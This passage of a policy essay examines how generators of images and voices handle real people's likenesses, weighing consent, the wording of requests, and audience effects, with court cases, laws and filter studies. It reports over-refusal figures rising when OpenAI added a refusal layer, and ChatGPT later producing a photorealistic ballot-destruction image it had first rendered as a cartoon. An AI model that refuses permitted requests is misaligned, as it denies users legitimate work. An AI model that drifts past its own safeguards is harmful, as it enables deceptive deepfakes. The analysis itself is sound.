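But that person may be able to forge the recording. The statement is public and never changes, so they could use a different cloning program to produce it in the politician's voice and submit it with a genuine speech. The two voices would match, but that would show only that the recordings sound like the same speaker, not that the politician read the statement. A service could ask for a fresh random sentence each time. That would stop a forger who splices old recordings together, but not one with a fast voice cloner, so the service would also need to detect synthetic speech or confirm the speaker's identity some other way. Restricting the feature to approved customers probably prevents much of this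 misuse at present, because a business that has dealt with a sales team is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous user.

Even a genuine statement records only the speaker's agreement that OpenAI may use the voice to create a synthetic model. It doesn't specify what the model may be made to say, for how long, or on whose behalf. An actor who thought the job was a telephone menu might find their voice used in political advertisements. A contract between the actor and the customer can set such limits, but a program that compares two recordings has no access to it.

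### Personality rights

Performers have been asking for laws to enforce their consent. On 30 November 2026, The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported on an open letter to the British Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman. The letter calls for politicians and members of the public, as well as performers, to have "personality rights" over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness.

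The right the signatories want differs a little from the rule in a voice assistant. People could use it against "malicious" replicas, so somebody would still have to decide what is malicious. The letter also covers traits that a speaker-matching program can't measure, such as a walk or a way of raising an eyebrow, so a company that wanted to respect such a right would need other tools.

### When the actor who agreed sounds like someone else

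A voice recorded by a consenting actor can still sound like someone else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company cast professional actors for GPT-4o's preset voices. OpenAI nevertheless withdrew one of the voices, Sky, after Scarlett Johansson's lawyers complained that it resembled hers. Critics of the consent view conclude that one person's permission can become a pretext for taking another person's likeness.

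Its defenders reply, reasonably, that the actor was born with that voice and has to earn a living with it, and that a famous person who could forbid its use would in effect own a whole range of human voices. But a company shouldn't choose or coach an actor in order to evoke the star, and emails and audition notes are better evidence of whether it did than any similarity score. A company with nine preset voices can also play each one to a panel of listeners before release, which takes little work because it has to happen only once per voice.

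The reply gets weaker as the number of voices grows, because no panel is going to listen to them all. OpenAI now lets all its API customers create voices for GPT-Live from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, and each organisation can keep up to 100 of them. OpenAI requires no consent recording for these voices, forbids requests to imitate a named person, and warns that the voices "aren't guaranteed to be unique". There is also no actor behind a described voice who could consent to its use. A strict reading of the consent rule would therefore ban these voices, while a lenient one would allow them because they copy nobody in particular. The lenient reading would not protect a real newsreader if one of the voices happened to sound exactly like them.

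### Satire, news and history

People rarely agree to be mocked. If a generator needs permission for every likeness, a head of state can block a sketch that portrays them as corrupt but approve a flattering campaign film. Documentary makers would also have trouble, because a general who died in 1815 can't consent and a living politician might refuse to appear in a reconstruction of a scandal.

This objection is weak for a voice assistant. Users can still ask for a satirical speech and hear it in a preset voice, journalists can play the real recording, and actors can do impressions. The assistant withholds only an imitation of the person's voice, and in return it gets a simple and reliable check. The objection is stronger for a product made for creating films, because the recognisable face is often the point of the joke.

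Defenders of the consent rule can allow exceptions for parody, journalism and the long dead. Sora's uneven treatment of the living and the dead was a rough attempt at the last of these. But each exception requires deciding what the work is for or how an audience will take it, which a list of people who have agreed can't settle. The rule then becomes a default, and other standards decide the contested cases. That seems a reasonable way to run a service, but it gives up most of the simplicity that made the rule appealing.

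### Verdicts on the four cases

The politician never agreed, so the false announcement counts as impersonation and the service blocks it. A service limited to preset voices can block it without having the politician's voice on file. If the politician had commissioned a true announcement and supplied a consent recording, the service would allow it, whereas a check based only on a resemblance score would not. The rule doesn't restrict the words, so an assistant could still read the false announcement aloud in a preset voice.

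The hired actor's voice is allowed, even though listeners mistook it for the star's, because the actor agreed and nobody copied the star. It would not be allowed if the company had picked the actor to imitate the star, but the service could detect that only with evidence from outside the recording.

A patient who has lost his voice has the clearest claim to a copy of it, since the person asking and the person copied are the same. But he can't read out the consent statement, and his old recordings won't contain it. A service that requires spoken consent would have to turn him away unless it also accepted other proof, such as an identity document together with confirmation from a speech therapist.

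Under this rule, a parody speech that uses a head of state's face is allowed only if the head of state has signed a release. Labelling the speech as parody makes no difference, because viewers can know it is a joke even if the head of state never agreed to the use of their face.

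## Judging by what the user asked for

One person may ask an image generator for a tired detective in a raincoat and get a face that looks like a well-known actor's, while another types the actor's name and gets the same face. People who judge by the request call the first picture a coincidence and the second an imitation. A similarity score can't distinguish the two, because the pictures may be identical. A list of people who have consented can't either, because the actor isn't on it in either case.

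Judging the request also has practical advantages. Reading a sentence takes far less compute than generating a minute of video, and if the service refuses at this stage, it generates nothing. It doesn't have to store anyone's face or voice. It can also tell users why it refused. They can understand and dispute "You asked for a named person", which is hard to do with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Companies often don't use this last advantage. When Hoag and colleagues sent prompts to commercial image models through developer interfaces, refusals usually returned a general code for filtered content. Google's Nano Banana returned an error marked "unknown".

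### Lists, classifiers, rewriting and refusals

The simplest method compares the prompt with a list of names. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it matches only spelling, so an entry for "Michael Jordan" meant to protect the basketball player also blocks a user who wants a birthday card for an uncle of the same name. The list catches nicknames only if somebody has added them, and finding them takes work. To keep aliases out of their description-only prompts, Hoag and colleagues had three language models suggest other names for each of their 201 subjects and then had language models check the suggestions. A list also can't identify someone from an uploaded photograph.

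A prompt classifier is a model trained to estimate whether a request breaks the rules. It uses the words around a name, so it can allow the uncle's card and stop a fake arrest photograph of the basketball player. It can also recognise nicknames that appeared in its training data. But if it reads only text, it can't tell what an uploaded picture shows. "Put him in handcuffs" is harmless when the picture is a drawing of a burglar, and possibly defamatory when it is a photograph of a neighbour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check that analyses the prompt and the uploaded picture together, intended to catch malicious edits.

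A service can learn something useful from an upload without identifying anyone. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company's 2025 image generator used a classifier to sort uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

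A service can rewrite a request instead of refusing it, for example by replacing a prime minister's name with "a politician in a dark suit". The user gets a picture, though not the one they wanted, and may never learn why. This causes less trouble when the user meant an uncle who shares the prime minister's name, since the model couldn't have drawn the uncle from his name anyway. A nickname gets through if the rewriting model doesn't recognise it, and an uploaded face stays in the picture unless the service also changes how it draws the face.

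OpenAI adopted a method of that last kind before the 2026 American midterm elections. In October it said that ChatGPT would turn pictures involving election interference into cartoons to make viewers less likely to take them for evidence. In *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) describes asking for a picture of an invented person destroying ballots and getting a cartoon. Later in the same conversation, however, ChatGPT produced a photorealistic version, which it had refused to do for a CNET reporter. Google's Gemini rejected Pearl's request altogether, a refusal that would also have blocked a satirist.

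In a product such as ChatGPT, the language model that talks to the user can also decline before it calls the image generator. It can use the whole conversation to judge the request, and it can ask which Michael Jordan the user means, but it can also be too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI measured the effect of adding this layer to its other checks, using conversations that outside testers had designed to get around them. Prohibited output fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal (refusing requests that OpenAI's policy allowed) rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and prohibited output hardly fell. These figures cover every kind of prohibited content, of which likenesses are a small part.

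In April 2026, OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reported on 685 prohibited pictures that the model had produced from deliberately difficult prompts. Checking the user's request would have caught 77% of them, and checking the resulting image would have caught 87%. About 19% would have been caught only by the image check, and 9% only by the request check. In the slower "thinking" mode, the request check caught just 48%. That mode turns many harmful requests into harmless ones, so the prohibited pictures that remain probably come from requests that look innocent.

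### OpenAI's opt-out for public figures

Until March 2025, OpenAI tried to stop its DALL·E image models from depicting any public figure. It dropped that policy when it released the image generator built into GPT-4o, which could often draw a famous person from a text prompt alone. OpenAI allowed depictions of adult public figures but let them opt out, and it kept its restrictions on violent, hateful, erotic and other harmful material. It expected the change to benefit education, history, satire and political speech.

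Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). A ban on public figures requires someone to decide who is one, and Jang didn't want the company to rule on who was "important enough". An opt-out list would let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves. Jang also thought that AI companies give too much weight to worst cases, that people shouldn't have to justify memes and other small pleasures against hypothetical disasters, and that companies rarely count the good uses a ban prevents. Better technical controls had also made a more permissive policy practical. The Decoder pointed to a commercial motive, since xAI and other competitors imposed fewer restrictions.

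Jang's point about status is a good argument against a ban on depicting public figures, but it doesn't show that silence should count as permission. People have to know about an opt-out before they can use it. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. A few weeks later, a commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to have heard of the option.

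An opt-out list also has the weaknesses of any other list of names. To enforce an opt-out when a user describes the person or uploads a picture instead of giving a name, a company would have to recognise the person's face. That would require the biometric template that judging by the request was supposed to make unnecessary.

The list does little for private people. A model can't draw someone from a name it never learned, so private people's faces come mainly from photographs that users upload. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), updated that July, required users to get explicit consent from anyone in a picture before editing it, but the software couldn't check whether they had.

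OpenAI didn't extend the permissive rule to realistic video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) described prompt filters and blocklists among the means of enforcing Sora's opt-in rule. By the following spring, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends if they first stated that everyone in them had agreed. The two products compare as follows:

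| Who appears | ChatGPT images, 2025 rules | Sora 2 video, until it closed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Living adult public figures | Allowed from a text prompt unless the person opts out | Blocked unless the person opts in |
| Private people in uploaded pictures | The user needs the person's explicit consent | Restricted at launch; later allowed if the user attested to consent |
| Children | No photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18; at launch, no edits of realistic photographs of children | Stricter limits on anything made from a picture of a young-looking person |

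When OpenAI paused Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr., it said that families "should ultimately have control" over such likenesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). American law on this varies. In California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after the death, according to Michigan Public (2025). A request check for historical figures would therefore need names, dates of death and a record of estates' objections.

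OpenAI's voice products, with their preset voices, are stricter than either.

OpenAI's general rules now depend more on whether an audience might be fooled. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit impersonation and prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording could cover a realistic photograph of a president but wouldn't cover an obvious cartoon. The company's cards for its two 2026 image models list more convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk and don't mention the opt-out list.

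Tests of how well OpenAI enforces its rules give very different results. OpenAI found that the main version of Images 2.5 showed users a prohibited picture 0.35% of the time on the company's own set of difficult political prompts. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, retested six image generators in October 2026, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real improvement at only one company, which Pearl identifies as OpenAI. That same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of NewsGuard's tests. The OpenAI and NewsGuard figures don't contradict each other, because OpenAI counted breaches of its own policy, whereas NewsGuard counted false pictures, many of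 which the policy may allow. The two also used different prompts.

### Written rules and actual refusals at other companies

Other companies' rules also differ in what they prohibit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, quotes a Character.AI rule against using the name or likeness of public or private people without permission "or outside of permissible contexts". The Amazon clause it quotes covers impersonation as a form of fraud. Read literally, Amazon's clause would allow an honest parody of a named person, and Character.AI's rule might too, depending on which contexts count as permissible.

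A model may be stricter or looser in practice than its company's written rule. In the Sony AI test, Amazon's two image models refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity, although the prompts asked only for "a depiction", with no attempt to deceive anyone. Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities at both the prompt and the image stage, but its Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused at most about 5% of the celebrity prompts. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of all prompts. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a company has no safeguards, because some models may draw a different face instead of refusing.

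### How often the models refused named and described people

Hoag and colleagues wrote nine prompts for each subject. Three contained the subject's name, and two of those added a description of up to 60 words. The other six gave only a description or a list of keywords.

Three models refused about 80% of the prompts containing a name: Amazon's Nova Canvas, Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Runway's Gen-4 Image. Most of the named prompts they accepted asked for company logos. They refused nearly every prompt that named a person or fictional character, and adding a description to the name made no difference. The three models the researchers ran on their own computers refused none of the prompts.

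When the name was absent, the average refusal rate across all fourteen models was only 7 to 8%. That average, like the 27 to 28% of such prompts that produced recognisable content, hides large differences between kinds of subject. The next table covers the longer descriptions and the keyword lists, and again counts refusals as no appearance:

| Subject described without its name | Refused | Recognisable content appeared |
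|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 4–6% | 7–8% |
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 47–48% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 8–9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Company logos | 1–2% | 31–34% |

The refusal rate for described celebrities is low, and two models, Titan Image G2 and Nano Banana, account for about 70% of those refusals. The other twelve refused about 2% of the celebrity descriptions on average. Gen-4 Image and Nova Canvas refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity but only 0–4% of the descriptions, so their refusals for real people evidently depend on the name.

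The models rarely refused requests for celebrities, yet celebrities still appeared least often. Refusals can't be the main reason, because the pattern also holds for the three models that refused nothing. Given keyword lists, those models produced recognisable content for 47 to 69% of the superheroes but only 1 to 6% of the celebrities.

A likelier reason is that a costume is much easier to specify in words than a face. A golden lasso and a tiara fit only one character, whereas the description of Daniel Craig fitted many men. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data, made the models unlearn their faces, or altered the faces in finished pictures. Companies have an extra reason to do this for real people, since a celebrity's face raises privacy-law questions that a superhero's doesn't.

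The results for the two OpenAI models fit this second explanation but don't prove it. DALL·E 3 dates from when OpenAI tried to prevent all depictions of public figures, and it produced the described celebrities for about 2% of prompts. GPT Image 1, the version of its 2025 generator for developers, produced them for 10 to 16%. Its refusal rate was slightly lower, but not by enough to explain the gap. The newer model may be better at following a description, or OpenAI may have stopped suppressing famous faces.

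### Likenesses that nobody named

A check that relies on names will miss most likenesses that users request by description. Reading the request also can't reveal an accidental likeness, such as the real person's face that appeared when a user asked for a blue T-shirt.

Refusal rates are also a poor guide to resemblance. Titan Image G2 refused 18 to 39% of the celebrity descriptions, while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which refused none, produced a recognisable image for only 6 to 15%. If the two generators are at all alike, most of the descriptions Titan refused would not have produced a recognisable image. It was impossible to tell from the error codes whether a company had rejected the prompt or had generated a picture and then suppressed it, so request checks alone may catch fewer than 4 to 6% of described celebrities.

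Defenders of the request view can reply that described likenesses are rare and usually weak. The figures support the claim that they are rare, at least for pictures. A described celebrity appeared in response to about one prompt in thirteen, and that may be an overestimate, because the automatic detector counted any recognisable person or logo, not just the person described. The detector gave only a yes or a no, so it is harder to say whether the likenesses are weak. The test didn't cover voices, and a famous accent might be easier to specify in a few words than a face.

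People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If only one in 100,000 showed a recognisable person whom nobody had named, that would be more than 30,000 pictures a week. Most would do little harm, because a user who wasn't looking for a particular person has no reason to pass the picture off as showing someone real. But a shop could unknowingly use such a picture in an advertisement, and the person shown would have a fair complaint even though the shop hadn't been dishonest.

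A company can close part of this gap by also checking the output and basing the amount of resemblance it allows on the request. It then needs reference pictures and recordings again, at least for the people it wants to protect.

### Applying the request rule to the four cases

A user who names a politician and asks for an announcement in their voice is plainly trying to produce a particular person, so the request counts as impersonation. A service can block it with a list of names. A service that allows public figures by default, as ChatGPT's image generator did after March 2025, would have to detect that the announcement is false, and a user who wants to spread a false announcement won't say it is false. The politician's own press office might make the same request to record a true announcement.

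Under this rule, the company that hired the actor did not impersonate the star, because it asked for the actor's voice and supplied the actor's recordings. The resemblance to the star is a coincidence. Taken literally, the rule would still count the result as an imitation of the actor, and the company would need the actor's contract to show that the actor had agreed to it. If the company had asked for a voice like the star's, the same recording would count as an impersonation of the star.

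The patient uploads recordings of a man's voice and writes that the voice is his own. Someone with a stolen voicemail could do the same. The service has to believe both or refuse both unless it asks for proof from outside the conversation.

The parody names a head of state, so a name list blocks it. A classifier that considers the stated purpose can let it through, and OpenAI wanted to permit this sort of use when it changed its policy. But anyone can type "parody", so the service could make the claim harder to abuse by putting the label in the video itself, where viewers would see it unless somebody cropped it out.

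## Judging by who would recognise the person and how the output is used

An accurate copy of a grandmother's voice reading a bedtime story harms nobody if the family made the recording and knows it is a copy. Using the same voice to phone her grandson and ask for money is fraud. A program that compares voices could score the two recordings alike, and both could come from the same sort of request, with a voice sample and some text to read. People who judge by recognition and effect look at the listener, in this case a grandson who recognises the voice, believes his grandmother is speaking, and loses money.

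On this view, an output impersonates someone when its likely audience would recognise the person in it and something bad follows. The audience may believe something false, a seller may profit from the person's identity without paying, or the output may degrade the person. Resemblance is not wrong in itself, so biographers, impressionists and families can otherwise use a likeness as they please. Courts decided such cases long before generative models existed, and their rulings show what evidence the test needs.

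### A sound-alike singer and a robot in a wig

American courts mostly handle these disputes under the right of publicity. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview from the law firm Wiley, describes it as protection against unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes.

The leading case on voices arose from a series of Ford commercials made in 1985. The agency Young & Rubicam wanted popular songs of the seventies sung by the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

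In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, Judge Noonan (1988) held that a seller commits a civil wrong in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He did not extend this to every imitation in an advertisement. The court sent the case to trial, and Midler won $400,000 from the advertising agency. The Supreme Court let the award stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

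Hedwig had agreed to sing, so a service that checked only whether the owner of the voice consented would have allowed the commercial. Nobody measured how similar the two voices were. The evidence of recognition came from listeners. People told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record, friends of Hedwig's thought Midler was singing, and a manager with no connection to Midler swore to having made the same mistake. But Noonan also relied on the agency's instructions to Hedwig. The case therefore partly supports judging by the request, because the same commercial would not have met the standard if the resemblance had been accidental.

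Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 over a radio commercial for snacks, in which a singer copied his raspy delivery. Waits had never made a commercial and believed that musicians shouldn't, according to WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Identity be Protected under U.S. Law?* A fee would not have repaired the harm, because listeners would have concluded he had given up a principle.

*White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992) goes further, because nobody was fooled. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Readers were meant to think of Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*. Judge Goodwin agreed with Samsung that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but he let her sue under the broader common-law right, which protects a person's identity however an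 advertiser evokes it. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

A face-comparison program might not have found a face on the robot, so the case is the clearest example of people recognising someone without a facial resemblance. But judges who wanted the court to rehear the case objected that famous people would now control anything that reminded viewers of them. If an image generator followed *White* outside advertising, it would have to block many harmless allusions.

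### Cloned voice actors in four countries

Unlike Midler and White, most people whose voices end up in synthetic speech aren't famous, and courts have recently had to decide whose recognition counts.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage alleged that Lovo, a company selling synthetic voices, told them their recordings were for research or for testing scripts, then sold clones of their voices under invented names. Ruling on these allegations before any trial, a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims, largely because the public didn't treat their voices as a sign of a product's source. But he let them pursue a claim under the state's civil rights law, which forbids using a person's voice for trade without written consent.

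The claim that failed was the one closest to the recognition view. If using a voice is wrong only when the public knows it, an unknown actor has little protection against a company that sells their voice to thousands of customers. The surviving claim requires commercial use without permission, but not fame.

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied the recognition test to a synthetic voice. A dubbing artist had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company that built a text-to-speech voice from them. The court held that her rights cover a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with her by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The media company owned the recordings, but this did not give it permission to have her voice cloned. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and ordered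 an apology.

In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled against a YouTuber who had used a clone of the voice of Bruce Willis's German dubbing actor to narrate two political videos. The channel also promoted a merchandise shop. The court held that the right to one's own voice covers an AI imitation, and that viewers might think the actor had agreed to take part. The satire defence failed because the jokes were about politics, not the actor, and his voice merely drew attention to them. The court awarded him €4,000, the licence fee it thought he could have charged.

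The leading test is narrower in Japan, where a voice actor's complaint about cloning has recently reached the courts. The test comes from a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a magazine that printed photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady beside an article on dieting to their dance moves. The court held that such a use breaches the right of publicity when its sole purpose is to exploit a celebrity's power to attract customers. The magazine won because the photographs illustrated the article. A Japanese defendant with another genuine purpose may therefore escape liability even if everyone recognises the voice.

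These rulings differ on whose recognition matters. The audience can be the general public, a profession or the viewers of one channel, and for the grandmother's voice it is a single household. A generator has to guess whether that audience would recognise the person, while a court can hear from colleagues and old friends, as it might in the broadcaster David Greene's suit against Google over a synthetic podcast voice.

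### The EU's deepfake definition and the NO FAKES Act

The EU AI Act includes parts of the same test in its definition of a deepfake, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The content must be able to mislead a viewer as well as resemble something real, so a cartoon of a prime minister doesn't qualify, however good the likeness. A forged letter doesn't qualify either, because the definition leaves out text.

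Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For works that are evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. It is sensible to judge whether content is a deepfake by how it would appear without its label. A very literal reading of the definition would exclude anything with an unmissable label, since it would no longer appear authentic, and this would make the labelling duty pointless.

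The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* leaves deception out of its definition of a digital replica and starts from permission instead. It would give people a property right in realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which heirs could hold for up to 70 years after the person's death. Its exceptions depend heavily on how the replica is used. They cover news, commentary, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting or negligible uses. Documentaries and biographies are also exempt unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

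The Judiciary Committee's version shifts the focus slightly further towards use. The original text exempted a replica "produced or used" in a news broadcast, while the amended text mentions only use. Complaints to a website now concern an "unauthorized use of a digital replica" rather than an unauthorised replica. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) also rewords the right so that people authorise the use of a replica. These changes are small, but they fit the idea that an unused replica wrongs nobody.

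| | EU AI Act | NO FAKES Act, as amended in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Must the output look real? | Yes, it must falsely appear authentic | Yes, it must be "highly realistic" |
| Does the person's permission matter? | No, a willing actor's deepfake still needs disclosure | Yes, permission removes liability |
| What does an AI label achieve? | It meets the duty to disclose | It is no defence |
| How does satire fare? | It needs a label that doesn't spoil the work | It is exempt |

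The texts treat labels differently because they address different harms. A label can prevent a false belief, but it doesn't help a singer whose voice is imitated to sell cars, because the voice still attracts customers after they learn that a computer made it.

The bill would not hold the maker of a generator liable for replicas that users publish unless the product is designed or marketed mainly to copy specifically identified people without authorisation, or has little other commercial purpose. Most of the responsibility would therefore fall on whoever publishes the replica, and companies that make general-purpose generators would decide what their models should refuse.

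The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Usage policies that turn on deception

AI companies' terms of use mostly follow the European emphasis on deception. OpenAI's current rule on likenesses, for example, depends on whether there is confusion about authenticity. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), since replaced, barred users from posing as a real person or organisation to deceive others about the source of content, unless they had permission or a legal right. The policy listed this under misinformation, next to bans on deceptive claims about people and laws.

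Under that wording, a user could ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a comic monologue in a president's style but couldn't post it as a leaked transcript. The rule also covered invented personas, so inventing a doctor to lend authority to false advice would have broken it even if the doctor resembled no real person. (A separate clause in the same policy used "impersonate" in a different sense, for an AI passing as a human.) A picture like Samsung's robot would probably be acceptable, because nobody would be misled about where it came from.

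Such policies are for users, who know how they intend to use the output. The company often doesn't know this, and it may learn of a breach only when somebody complains. To apply the rule before release, it has to find evidence in the output itself that deception is likely.

### AudioGuard's two thresholds

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a filter that works roughly this way. The first part analyses the sound using ECAPA-TDNN, the program described earlier, with a small added network that gives separate confidence scores for each of more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice and for sounds such as gunfire. The second part transcribes the speech, and a language model scores the transcript for fifteen kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and misinformation.

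A rule then combines the scores. For a public figure's voice spreading misinformation, it fires only if

v ≥ τ₁ and c ≥ τ₂

Here v is the confidence that a listed public figure is speaking, c is the confidence that the words are misinformation, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds. This particular rule allows a clip of a famous voice reading a recipe, and also a clip of an unknown voice spreading misinformation. The operator decides whether a triggered rule blocks the clip or sends it for review, and can change the rules without retraining either part.

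Requiring both scores reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose the voice part wrongly flags 2% of harmless clips and the word part wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag only 0.1%. But if the voice part catches 95% of the clips it should and the word part catches 90%, together they catch only 85.5%.

Kang and colleagues tested the AudioGuard filter on a speech collection where an answer counted as correct only if it got both the voice and the content right. AudioGuard scored 0.832, against 0.357 for Google's Gemini 3 and 0.289 for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The general-purpose models mostly understood the words. Gemini 3 judged the content correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% for AudioGuard, so nearly the whole gap came from identifying voices.

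That gap may be weaker evidence of a difference in ability than it seems. The test required the models to name the celebrity, and a program accepted only an exact match. If GPT-Audio was trained, like GPT-4o, not to name people from their voices, it would lose marks for refusing, and the scores don't separate refusals from wrong names.

Another result can't be right as printed. On a second set of clips, from attempts to misuse voice-generation software, AudioGuard scored 0.890 for voice and content together but 0.790 for voice alone. A clip that passes both tests must pass the voice test, so the combined score can't be higher. The comparison on the main speech test doesn't depend on these figures, but the error is a reason not to rely on small differences elsewhere.

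The choice of thresholds matters a great deal:

| Both thresholds set at | Score on the speech test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.215 |
| 0.3 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 |
| 0.7 | 0.743 |
| 0.9 | 0.332 |

Kang and colleagues always moved the two thresholds together in this experiment. A service might do better by setting them separately, for instance by accepting weaker evidence of a famous voice when the words are plainly a request for bank details.

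The test also left out the hardest material. It included thousands of harmless clips chosen to look suspicious, such as news reports and safety training, which is a good way to expose over-blocking. But Kang and colleagues kept only the examples on which all three checkers agreed. That would tend to remove satire that one person calls misinformation and another calls a joke, and this view needs testing on such cases.

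The detector is also limited to a list of voices fixed in advance. That list is much longer than the test collection's, which had a little over 50 speakers, but it doesn't include the grandmother. A rule against fraud could still catch her imitator from the words alone, but that decision wouldn't depend on the likeness.

AudioGuard also has no model of an audience. The part that checks words can't verify from a transcript whether a minister really resigned this morning. A commercial in a copy of Midler's voice would probably pass, because praising a car isn't among the fifteen risks. An operator could add a rule that blocks any listed voice, but that rule would apply the resemblance view.

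### When the generator can't see where a clip will go

All the court cases concerned a finished use, with a known publisher and real listeners, but a generator has to decide before the output is used. The same clip of a senator resigning could go into a television drama or be sent to voters the night before an election, and nothing in the audio would show which. Critics conclude that a rule about effects, though suitable for judges, is useless for software.

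Supporters can answer that a clip may be used in ways the software can't predict. A label in the middle of the picture or a spoken notice at the start travels with the file and protects honest viewers, and anyone who removes it has shown some intent to deceive. But removing it is often easy, and a label does nothing about exploitation. Watermarks like the one in GPT-Live's audio are harder to notice and so less likely to be cropped out by accident, but they help only listeners who have the means to check, which the grandson on the telephone doesn't.

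Another reply is that the platform where the clip appears should decide, since it can see the caption and the account behind it. The NO FAKES Act would require services to remove a replica after a valid complaint, and some of them to keep matching copies from being posted again. But takedown happens after the first viewers have been misled, and it doesn't help with private calls.

The bill could also be hard on satirists. To contest a removal, an uploader must sign in front of a notary and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the use is lawful. A service that chooses to restore the video must then wait at least 14 days, so a parody removed ten days before an election would stay down until after the vote. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false complaints should discourage some abuse, but a satirist would have to go to court to collect it.

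Stricter defaults for realistic output seem to me the most practical reply, because a generator can estimate how often a kind of clip misleads people, even though it can't tell where one clip will go. Suppose a realistic, unlabelled video of a politician misleads its audience in one use out of 20, a cartoon version does so in one out of 1,000, and the average damage when it happens is 1,000 units. The expected damage is 50 units for the realistic video and 1 for the cartoon. If refusing a legitimate user does 10 units of damage, the service should refuse the realistic video and allow the cartoon.

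The figures are invented, and a company would have to estimate the real ones from complaints and published misuse. OpenAI's decision to turn election pictures into cartoons follows the same logic. Such a default still restricts honest users because of dishonest ones. A documentary maker who needs a realistic face, for example, gets a cartoon. The approach is also harder to apply to audio, because a voice has no obvious equivalent of a cartoon that an impressionist could still use.

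### The politician, the actor, the patient and the parody

The false announcement is impersonation on any version of this view, because voters would recognise the politician and believe something untrue. It may be harder to detect, because "Your polling station has moved to the school" is an ordinary sentence, and a filter that checks only the wording would have no grounds to block it. A service would do better to refuse realistic official statements by serving politicians unless the politician's office has verified the request. This would still allow true announcements that the office had commissioned.

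Supporters of this view disagree about the hired actor's voice. Many listeners mistake it for the star's, so under a strict audience test it is impersonation even though nobody planned it. *Midler* requires deliberate imitation, so the company would not be liable under it. The NO FAKES Act exempts purely coincidental resemblance, but only if the person has no public recognition or the likeness has no commercial value, so the exemption would not cover a resemblance to a star. I think intent is the better test here, provided the company doesn't exploit the mistake. It could credit the actor by name and keep the voice out of advertisements that the star would seem to endorse.

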